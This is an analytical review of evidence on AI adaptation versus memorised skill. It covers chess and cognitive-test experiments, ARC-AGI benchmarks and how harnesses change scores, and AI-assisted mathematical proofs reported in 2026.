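Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, expect ordinary engineering to fix most of the weaknesses but think fixing memory storage will take a breakthrough, perhaps as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gives a 50 percent chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030.

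Some AI systems may be dangerous without a high total score. Hendrycks and colleagues note that AI able to produce a pandemic pathogen or launch sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure could arrive before AGI.

### Experiments that try to separate the two abilities

Since a model's developers rarely publish its training data, it is hard to know which problems are new to it. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, got around this with a game whose common positions anyone can look up. They borrowed their distinction from Chollet's work on learning efficiency and collected 1,500 positions in three equal groups:

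- Familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games.
- For the intermediate group, the researchers played ten random legal moves for each side and discarded any position that was in the database.
- For the unfamiliar group, they scattered the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, which creates boards that would almost never arise in play.

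The models received each position as text and had to name the strongest move. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, at its lowest reasoning setting, gave an illegal move in 0.2 percent of familiar positions, 8.2 percent of intermediate ones and 51.6 percent of unfamiliar ones. For Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking off, the rates were 2.2, 17.0 and 72.0 percent. Leela Chess Zero, a specialised chess program, made no illegal moves.

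The rules are the same in all three groups, so a model that had fully learned them should not break them more often when the pieces are in odd places. However, Pleiss and colleagues counted notation errors as illegal moves, and these made up nearly half of Claude's illegal moves. The overall pattern held when they scored a second notation. No people took the test, and the random boards may be harder for reasons other than novelty.

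GPT-5 played chess much better when it reasoned for longer. A chess program estimated each move's loss in pawns, with an illegal move counted as ten. With moderate instead of minimal reasoning, GPT-5's average loss fell from about 8.5 pawns to 3 on unfamiliar boards, and from about 0.5 to 0.12 on familiar ones. The second fall is larger as a percentage, and Pleiss and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation. That seems too strong, because better recall alone seems unlikely to save more than five pawns per move on boards that almost certainly appear in no game record. Still, a loss of 3 pawns per move would usually decide a game between strong players.

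Chess tests whether a model can apply known rules to strange situations. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also tested whether models can discover the rules. Ten models took three tests adapted from ones psychologists use with people. One was a matrices test. In another, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that cannot contain one. The third was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player matches cards by shape, colour or number without knowing which one counts. After five correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning.

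The best models matched or exceeded the human range on all three tests when the tests were in text, though the human groups had only 9 or 11 people. The models did worse with images. GPT-5's score on the box test rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the researchers added a text description to the picture, even though the description contained no new information about the boxes. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models also score 15 to 40 points higher on matrices when given text descriptions. Some apparent failures of fluid reasoning are therefore probably failures to read a picture.

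Of the three tests, card sorting is the closest to adaptation within a task, and the models did best on it. This conflicts with Hendrycks and colleagues, who use the same test as their example of adaptation and gave GPT-5 a score of zero for it. They ran GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, while Haznitrama and colleagues allowed up to 4,000 tokens (pieces of text) of reasoning per turn and supplied the history of earlier moves. These differences in setup may explain the conflicting results.

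When weaker models sorted pictures of cards, they made most of their mistakes after they had found the right rule. They stopped following it, or went back to a rule that the feedback had shown to be wrong. In a real job, a supervisor might see such a system learn a new procedure correctly and reasonably stop checking its work, just before it went back to the old procedure.

### One factor across many models

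Researchers can also run a factor analysis on AI models, treating each model as a person. Haznitrama and colleagues did this with the scores of 156 language models on ten common benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. So a model that does better than others on one of these benchmarks usually does better on the rest, much as Spearman found with people.

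But the factor may have a different cause. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies in which models' abilities rise with the amount of computing power used to train them. A company that can afford a larger model can usually also afford more data and better engineers, so its model improves at many things at once. A company that spent all its money on knowledge and none on reasoning might produce a model that doesn't fit the pattern, with vast skill but weak learning. A correlation among existing models can't rule out such an exception.

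The analysis could also miss an important weakness if all the models share it. If all 156 models scored zero on storing long-term memories, adding a memory test would not produce a second factor, because the models would not differ on it. Ten benchmarks that developers already use may also leave out other abilities.

### Whether the tests measure the same thing in machines

*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Reddy, 2025) argues that applying human ability tests to language models is a category error. The tests grew out of differences among people, who have limited working memory and forget over time. A language model processes its whole context in parallel and can have read more than any person.

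Reddy gave models questions on four of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll abilities and marked each answer in two ways. An exact-match score gave credit only for answers identical to the expected one. A second language model judged whether the answer contained the right idea, whatever its wording. On crystallized knowledge, all eight models in the results scored 100 percent by exact match but only 25 to 62 percent from the second model. Across all 1,800 evaluations, the correlation between the two scores was 0.175.

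These results look more like a scoring mistake than a discovery about machine intelligence. An answer identical to the correct one must contain the right idea, so a working judge should have given it full credit. Reddy's own example shows the opposite pattern, in which a model that answers a question about France's capital with a full sentence about Paris gets 0 for exact match and 1 from the judge. Reddy reports testing nine models, but the paper's list includes one twice. Reddy calculates that eight perfect scores would occur by chance about once in $10^{120}$ attempts, but this assumes the models were guessing each answer with even odds. Models that knew the answers could all get perfect scores without any coincidence.

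On mathematics, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 30 percent under exact matching and 98 percent under the judge. One would expect this gap when a model explains its answers on a test that accepts only a single number. The gap is a good reason to change the marking, but it doesn't show that a model's mathematical ability is impossible to measure.

A better form of the objection starts from the distinction in *AI Evaluation* (2014) between tasks, which are measuring instruments, and abilities, which are the *constructs* those instruments are supposed to measure. A 40-word vocabulary test can estimate how many thousands of words a person knows because hardly anyone has studied just those 40. If a model's training data included the test and its answers, a perfect score would be evidence only about those 40 words. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend rewording the questions or using similar ones,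 and they describe the tasks in general terms so that testers are not tied to one set of questions.

Even with new questions, people and models can fail the same test for different reasons. In the box test, people averaged 0.90 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves, so most of their difficulty was remembering. The models always had the record, and several still scored close to zero on the harder picture version. Haznitrama and colleagues accept that the adapted test no longer measures the ability to hold information in mind, but argue that it still measures how well a model uses and updates information. This seems right as long as nobody compares the models' scores directly with those of people who had no record.

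Whether a machine's abilities resemble a person's matters more for some uses of a test score than for others. An office that wants a system to remember last week's instructions can test exactly that, whether or not the system's memory works like a person's. Using a score to predict performance on something else is a problem, because the evidence for such predictions comes from people.

Haznitrama and colleagues checked three such predictions. Scores on the picture version of the matrices test correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, but only six models had both scores. Across ten models, the box test correlated at 0.43 with a test of answering questions over a long conversation, and card sorting correlated at 0.24 with a test of switching between tasks, but neither correlation was statistically significant. These results are too little evidence to predict from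 a card-sorting score how a model would handle an unfamiliar fault in a power station.

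## Benchmarks built from unfamiliar tasks

Chess and card sorting are well known, so a model may have read a great deal about them. Another way to test adaptation is to invent tasks and keep them secret. François Chollet started the best-known series of such tests, ARC-AGI, in 2019, when he also defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. The ARC Prize Foundation now runs the series. For most of its history, it supported the idea that AI systems have far more skill than ability to adapt. In 2026, scores rose so quickly that the series became some of the best evidence against that idea, although only for adaptation within a task.

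### The puzzles that came first

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, a rule such as "fill every enclosed shape with yellow" turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, which takes people about 30 seconds on average. The winning program in the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the hidden puzzles, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's paper on its newest test. The program tried combinations of operations that its programmers had written by hand.

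Language models did poorly on ARC-AGI for years, even as developers trained them on more text. Scores rose once models began to reason at length before answering. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent when it used 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained that version on ARC Prize's public practice puzzles.

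ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format but needs several steps of reasoning, and people take about five minutes per puzzle. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24 percent at $0.20 per puzzle, as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) records. A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won the grand prize with 91.25 percent on hidden puzzles, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). The large commercial models had reached that level sooner. In March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* already described both sets of puzzles as effectively saturated.

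The foundation believes that some of this progress came from preparation, whether or not developers intended it. A developer can have a model make up similar puzzles and solve them, then check the answers automatically and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, most new puzzles will be close to one that the model has practised. As evidence, the foundation cites its test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, in which it sent the grids as numbers without naming the benchmark or explaining which number stood for which colour. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC-AGI's colour code.

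This is good evidence that ARC-AGI material was in Gemini's training data. It doesn't show that Gemini had seen the hidden puzzles, or how much the familiarity helped. But specialised preparation can earn a fair number of points. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one competition entry, a network of only 76 million parameters trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger scored 13.33 percent on the public puzzles with a program that contains no neural network.

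### Games without instructions

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 with a new format. It consists of 135 small games, each with several levels. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, has a few keys and an undo button, and can sometimes click on a cell. Nothing on the screen moves until the player acts. The instructions tell the model that it is playing a game and should win, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning.

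The designers avoided numbers, letters, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so that general knowledge would help little. They also considered two games too similar if one program could play both while being less than half as long as two separate programs. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Its statement that people can solve all the games therefore means that some people can solve each one.

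Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation uses another 55, the *semi-private* set, to test commercial models, and reserves the last 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones, and most of their mechanics are different.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs, because an efficient learner should not have to try everything. For each level, the formula is

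$$S_l = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

and for a whole game it is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}, \; \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l \, S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

- $h_l$ is the human baseline for level $l$, roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it.
- $a_l$ is the number of actions the AI system took.
- $S_l$ is the score for the level, which is 0 if the system did not complete it.
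- $n$ is the number of levels, and $k$ is the number the system completed.
- $E$ is the score for the game. Level 5 counts five times as much as level 1, because the first level is deliberately easy.

The benchmark score is the average of $E$ over all the games. The limit of 1.15 prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating a game's score. (The paper gives the highest possible level score as 115 percent, though the formula as printed would allow 132.)

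Suppose the human baseline for a level is 20 actions and the agent takes 40. The ratio is 0.5, so the agent scores 0.25. If this is the third of five levels and the agent matches the baseline on the other four, its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 4 + 5) / 15, or 85 percent. If it gets stuck after the third level instead, its score is (1 + 2 + 0.75) / 15, or 25 percent. An agent that finishes all five levels with twice the baseline number of actions also scores 25 percent. The same total can therefore describe a slow learner that always succeeds or a quick one that fails when the game gets hard, even though these would be very different systems to put in charge of anything.

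Testers stop the agent once it has used five times the human median number of actions, which is 100 in this example. Finishing on the hundredth action would earn only 4 percent, so the cutoff has little effect on the score.

A score of 100 percent is also well above the human average. The baseline leaves out people who gave up on a level, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's game logs that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

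### From below 1 percent to 100

The table gives official scores on the semi-private games, in percent. The *standard harness* gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The *Provider Adapter* also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
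| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | spring | 0.4 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2 | – |

The December figures come from Faisal's report of the results the foundation released on December 4. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) had already reported GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score, the first by any model, in November.

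The early failures are what one would expect from a skill-heavy system. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of the two models playing. Most often, a model noticed what a key did but never worked out what it was for. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth move that one key turned a container, and by its sixth it had seen another key pour paint. It never combined the two actions to paint the pattern shown in the corner, and it scored zero.

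The models' existing knowledge also misled them. They kept mistaking the games for ones in their training data, such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated a game about matching keys as the brick-breaking game Breakout, and wasted its moves testing rules that did not apply.

Models sometimes won a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 beat the first level of another game in 37 moves while mistakenly believing that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough to win anyway, so an observer who watched only that level would have had no reason to worry. The second level required pushing pieces and matching shapes, but the model built on its mistaken theory and never recovered.

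The foundation used AI coding agents to find these patterns and then checked them by hand. Because GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the normal test, the foundation studied it in a different mode that produced more explanation. Some of the failures may not have been failures to learn. In one game, GPT-5.5 correctly described a mirror effect, then again suggested that the game might be Tetris, Frogger or Pong. The foundation describes this as difficulty in turning observations into a theory, but it could equally be forgetting. In July, OpenAI found a cause of forgetting in the harness.

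### What the harness changes

OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve open problems in mathematics but scored 7.8 percent on these games. Its researchers found in the recordings that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters.

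The researchers changed two settings, both of which OpenAI uses in its own products. They kept the reasoning from move to move, and they turned on *compaction*, which summarises a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off its beginning. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI obviously had an interest in a higher score, but the foundation later found a similar effect when it tested GPT-6 Astra itself. ARC Prize published the score and the cost of each run:

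| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness (percent) | Score, Provider Adapter (percent) | Cost, standard harness (thousand dollars) | Cost, Provider Adapter (thousand dollars) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26 | 17 |
| extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37 | 18 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 | 41 | 19 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48 | 19 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38 | 21 |
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 | 50 | 23 |

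With the adapter, the reasoning setting made almost no difference. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none" than in the standard harness at maximum effort. The bottom row looks odd, since a model that does no private reasoning should have little for the adapter to preserve. A plausible explanation is that Astra did its thinking in its visible replies instead. That would also explain why "none" beat "low" in the standard harness, which carries visible notes forward but not private reasoning.

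The 99.9 percent run cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra needed little experience of each game but a lot of computation to learn from it.

NVIDIA (2026) built a more elaborate harness called AVO and first used it to speed up programs that run on its graphics chips. In that work, AVO explored more than 500 ideas and kept 40 versions of the program. It has a lasting memory, can write and run code, and includes a supervisor that watches for stalled progress and can step in. For ARC-AGI-3, the engineers kept the same agent and changed only the task-specific tools and evaluation. In August, with Claude Opus 5 as its model, AVO completed all 183 levels of the public games and scored 100 percent.

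NVIDIA compares this with a baseline of 30 percent for Opus 5 alone. That appears to be the official score, which comes from the harder hidden games, so the comparison probably exaggerates the gain. Scores on the public games are also weak evidence, because a program released by the foundation gets 100 percent on them just by replaying human moves. The foundation leaves public scores off its official leaderboard.

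*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to explaining why such harnesses work. Its harness has the model write its theory of the game as a computer program. The harness then checks the program against every move so far, searches inside it for a good plan, and carries out the plan one move at a time. If the game does something the program did not predict, the harness stops and asks the model to revise its theory. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2 percent on the public games with Schema, compared with 58.7 percent with an ordinary coding harness that already allowed notes and code.

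The researchers then removed one part at a time, using an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the ten games that took people the most moves. The full harness scored 72.9 percent. The score fell to 62.3 without the check against past moves, 59.2 without the planning tools, 58.8 when the model was allowed to write its theory in ordinary prose, and 52.4 without the check during play. In one level, a player has to reach a goal before running out of energy, and each refuelling station works only once. Without the check during play, the model assumed that it could use a station again. It made 42 more moves after the first sign that it was wrong, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy.

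This danger is familiar outside games. A system with a good theory and a good plan can still do damage by carrying on after the facts no longer fit them. Here, fairly simple, ordinary software caught many of those errors.

### Whether the model or the whole system adapts

Constantin's title attributes Astra's score to the harness, which seems too strong. OpenAI's two settings contain no information about any game. They can help a model use its ability, as paper helps people do long division, but they don't supply that ability. With them, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3 percent on the easier public games, while Astra got 99.9 percent on the hidden games with similar memory. Most of that difference must come from the model.

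Credit is harder to assign with Schema, because its designers supplied a method as well as a memory. They decided that the model should test its theory against all the evidence and stop when a prediction failed, which is a large part of what scientists learn in their training. The model still has to come up with the theory, so the credit is shared, and there is probably no exact way to divide it.

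In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use but rejects a harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. This rule is sensible for a public ranking. In April the foundation planned to report official scores without any such harness, but since September it has listed results for both the standard harness and the adapter.

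Risk depends on the whole system, including the harness around the model. Companies and criminals who deploy an AI agent will normally give it a memory, and better harnesses can appear long after a model's release. Zeng and colleagues tested four combinations of model and reasoning effort, and none scored above 20.2 percent in the basic harness. With the same weights in the Schema harness, all four scored at least 86.1 percent. A regulator who had tested those models only in the basic harness would have concluded that they could not cope with unfamiliar rules, and would have been wrong once Schema existed.

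The same results can also lead a buyer to overestimate a system. A hospital might buy a model because it scored 99.9 percent, then connect it to old software that discards its reasoning after each step. The hospital would then be using something closer to the system that scored 62.7 percent, or the one that scored 17.5 percent if it also chose a low reasoning setting to save money. A safety test should therefore use the buyer's harness, while a test of how much harm someone could do by misusing the model should use the best harness anyone has.

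### How unfamiliar the games were

Developers had strong reasons to prepare for ARC-AGI-3, since they cite the scores in their announcements. They could have trained their models on thousands of invented games with coloured grids and unexplained keys. The foundation calls this *domain-specific overfitting*, and its experience with Gemini 3 suggests that something similar happened with the puzzles. If it happened again, the hidden games would be new only in their details, and Astra would have shown skill at this kind of game more than an ability to adapt.

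Outsiders can't rule this out without seeing the training data, and the history of the series makes the suspicion somewhat more plausible. In March 2026 models had nearly mastered the puzzles but scored below 1 percent on the games, so whatever they had learned from one format carried over badly to the next. OpenAI's experiment weakens this argument a little, since part of the drop came from the harness. But tripling GPT-5.5's score of 0.4 percent would still have left it close to zero.

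Several facts count against the suspicion. The hidden games overlap little with the public ones, so memorising the public games would not be enough. Zeng and colleagues note that models with training data from before the games' release scored up to 30 percent in the basic harness, and those models can't have learned much from the published games. Astra also did not win by trying everything, since at maximum effort with the adapter it used on average 51.7 percent fewer actions per level than the human baseline. The foundation had expected action counts to keep distinguishing people from machines even after machines could finish the games, but once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

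Astra's notes also look like those of a system figuring something out. It invented a shorthand for each game to record the positions of objects, the lengths of moving parts and the order of the next steps. When the foundation gave it a place to run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, added rules for combat when it met guards, and then added a model of how the patrols moved. A system that had memorised the game would not need to work it out in stages.

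Performance on other games is even more useful, because practice with coloured grids should help less there. Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on the 21 public games of DiG-bench, the text games on which Gemini 3.1 Pro had done so badly. In the basic harness, Astra won 11 games at medium reasoning effort and 19 at maximum. With Schema, it won 19 at medium and all 21 at maximum. At medium effort, Schema also cut the lives Astra lost from 96 to 34. These games are public too and, like ARC-AGI-3, are short and have hidden rules. But they use strings of characters instead of pictures, so Astra would have needed fairly broad preparation to do well at both.

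A smaller worry is that the semi-private games could leak. To test a commercial model, the foundation has to send them through the developer's own servers, which it acknowledges carries a small risk. By November, OpenAI's servers had handled the games for Astra at six levels of reasoning in two harnesses. There is no evidence that OpenAI took advantage of this exposure, but it makes GPT-6.2's 100 percent slightly weaker evidence than GPT-6's 99.9 percent.

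The competition largely avoids that problem, because entries have to run without internet access on games that very few people have seen. Tufa Labs won with 72.56 percent, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard. It ran an open model on a single graphics card and had nine hours to play. The system did not train on the test games. While playing, it wrote confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code into files it could read later. Frieder designed the system for this benchmark, so its score does not answer the objection that high scores reflect preparation. But it shows that a fairly modest system can learn unfamiliar rules without a laboratory's servers.

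Preparation probably explains some of the rise but is unlikely to explain most of it. The strongest remaining doubt is how far the ability extends beyond short games like these.

### What remains of the premise

In these results, the best AI systems of late 2026 adapt better than most people in games with fixed rules, when they have a memory of their own reasoning. This makes it hard to argue that they adapt poorly within a task. Anyone who still calls them skill-heavy must mean that they learn poorly on other kinds of tasks or in another way.

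ARC Prize says that its games have a narrow format and do not represent the complexity of the real world. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every game has a definite end that its designers know can be reached. The player can think as long as it likes between moves, and a mistake often wastes only a few actions. An agent that takes over the accounts of a failing company would have none of these advantages. It would face unreliable information, other people changing their plans, and mistakes that it could not undo. A high score on the games would give some reason to expect the agent to adapt better than the models of early 2026, but it wouldn't show how much better.

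The evidence is much less relevant to continual learning. The benchmark does not test lasting improvement after deployment, since the score would not show whether the fiftieth game went better because of the previous forty-nine. ARC Prize sometimes uses the term "continual learning" for carrying a lesson from one level of a game to the next. The designers made the games as different from each other as they could, so there is little knowledge to accumulate across them. A harness could keep files like Frieder's for months and build up knowledge of a workplace, but that would need a separate test.

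The games don't require much invention either, because the player has to discover an idea that a designer has already had. Astra's shorthand and the small programs it wrote were new, but they combined well-known techniques of notation and search.

The foundation plans to launch its next test, ARC-AGI-4, in the first quarter of 2027, according to Faisal. The test will focus on invention, with tasks that require new ideas and not just the application of known ones. The organisers call the difference between these two abilities the "invention gap". They accept that AI can now work through open problems exhaustively once someone has stated them formally, as recent proofs in mathematics show. The new test is therefore about abilities that those proofs may not have needed. In September the foundation was also considering how to test recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their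 own successors.

Such a test will be much harder to score than ARC-AGI-3, where a computer can detect a win and count the moves. With a new idea, there may be no single right answer, and the judges have to determine whether the model produced the idea itself or took it from existing text. That makes contamination a bigger problem than in the games. If ARC-AGI-4 allows long projects, the choice of harness will probably matter at least as much as before, and a score near zero in the first month should be treated as weak evidence until people have tested the models with adequate memory.

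## Research results and learning on the job

A player can win every ARC-AGI-3 game without inventing anything or remembering anything from last week. Research and ordinary jobs test those two abilities much better. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced proofs that some leading mathematicians had expected to take decades, so it is now hard to argue that they can't invent at all. There is less evidence on learning at work, and it is less favourable to the models.

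### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Under the hypothesis, all the zeros that matter for this purpose have a real part of 1/2.

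*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps the argument. It starts from a weighted sum over the primes:

$$G(y) = \sum_{n \le y} \Lambda(n)\left(\frac{y}{n} - 1\right) - y \log y + (1+\gamma)\,y$$

Here $\Lambda(n)$ is $\log p$ if $n$ is a power of a prime $p$ and 0 otherwise, while $\gamma$ is a constant of about 0.577. The sum measures how far the primes deviate from their expected distribution. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, the proof constructs combinations of such sums that stay below $x^{1/2 + 9\varepsilon}$ throughout arbitrarily late stretches of numbers.

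A zero with real part $\beta$ above 1/2 would make the sums swing by roughly $x^{\beta}$. If $\beta$ were 0.6, choosing $\varepsilon = 0.01$ would put the ceiling at $x^{0.59}$, and at $x = 10^{100}$ the swings would be about ten times the ceiling, ignoring constants. So there is no such zero. The zeta function's symmetry pairs every zero with real part below 1/2 with one above 1/2, so there are none below 1/2 either.

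Alpöge and Claude both contributed to the hard part, which is establishing the ceiling. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account at length. Alpöge was combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and found the right full-scale setting for them. The argument builds on one that Stepanov used on an easier, related problem, but Stepanov's relies on multiplicity, a property that is hard to find among whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude imitated this property with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested using about $\sqrt{X}$ steps for a sum of length $X$. Alpöge gives this as one example among tens of equally startling suggestions.

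So a person chose the direction, and Claude did much of the work needed to finish the proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed its human guide. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), a round-up of reactions, contrasts it with OpenAI's October release of several hundred results, most of which came from a single prompt. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage wonders in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) how much of Alpöge's success is due to skill with AI systems and how much to better models and more computing power. An earlier attempt gives a little evidence that guidance mattered. Anthropic had asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis and got a lesser result as a by-product, but the model may have improved between the two attempts.

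Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Independent checks found no errors (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Five days later Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, so most of the original length was unnecessary.

Explaining the proof has gone more slowly. Rubinstein's 265-page guide reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that leaves out a key arithmetic bound. Mathematicians know the theorem is true but can't yet fully explain why.

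### Two results in computer science

The exponent of matrix multiplication, $\omega$, describes how the work of multiplying two square tables of numbers grows with their size. Doubling the side of the tables multiplies the work by about $2^{\omega}$. The schoolbook method has an exponent of 3, so doubling the side multiplies the work by eight. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen found a method that multiplies it by only seven. OpenAI's October method lowers the exponent to 9/4, which multiplies the work by about 4.76, and OpenAI's proof of 24 November shows that no method can have a lower exponent.

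The second half surprised specialists more. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent was 2. Aaronson doubted that, but expected that proving any value above 2 would be almost as hard as proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in the field. A faster method can be found by trying many constructions and keeping the best, but a proof that none exists must rule out every possible construction, so this result is harder to explain as a lucky find. OpenAI lists no human authors on its recent papers, so outsiders can't easily tell what its staff contributed.

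The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is about polynomials whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose output lies between 0 and 1. The *influence* of an input is, roughly, how much the output changes when that input flips. The conjecture states that if the polynomial has degree $d$ and its output varies substantially, then some input has an influence of at least 1 divided by a fixed power of $d$. The conjecture doesn't apply to the average of a million random bits, which has degree 1 and hardly depends on any single bit, because that average is nearly always close to one half and so varies too little.

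Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had already shown that if their conjecture holds, then on most random inputs a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer reads of the data than a classical computer needs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes how a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof. The system found it on the third day of a run, according to Swayne's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026).

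An AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, but people supplied the question, the reason to care about it and the software around the model. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson notes that the result rules out speedups most experts didn't believe in anyway. The proof is therefore good evidence that an AI system can find a difficult argument, but almost no evidence about whether it would have thought of the conjecture.

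### New ideas or new combinations

In March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao expected that proving the Riemann hypothesis would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Descriptions of the proof so far fit a new connection better. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio sees in the proof most of the number theory of the last 50 years (cited in Torres). In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked it as the least "digested" of three AI-assisted results announced on the same day.

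In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador tried to measure this breadth by sorting the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics, with Claude's help. Two of the proofs came from AI, the Riemann proof and OpenAI's proof on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow, and people had found the other three. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 fields, and 29 percent of its links joined steps in different fields. Both figures were the highest of the five. The numbers are rough because Zador, who is not a mathematician, assigned the steps from file names and the names of results. They also don't measure whether a link is new, since a proof could connect two fields many times in a well-known way.

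Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's brute force at chess. The comparison fits the breadth of Claude's search, because a model that has read every field's literature can look for tools where a specialist would not. But it makes the search sound too mechanical. A chess position usually has a few dozen legal moves, while a mathematician can introduce any definition at any point, so a person or model has to guess which few are worth trying. Claude's guess about the length of the chain looks like that kind of judgement.

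An October proof by OpenAI gives clearer evidence of a new concept. It settles the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, read the paper the night it came out. In messages that Aaronson reproduces in *Shtetl-Optimized*, Moshkovitz complained about the writing but described "a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of writing information with enough redundancy that a test can detect errors. This one was neither of the two codes Moshkovitz named as familiar, though Moshkovitz still suspected that a proof with a more natural code exists. This is one expert's first impression, but Moshkovitz would recognise a standard tool.

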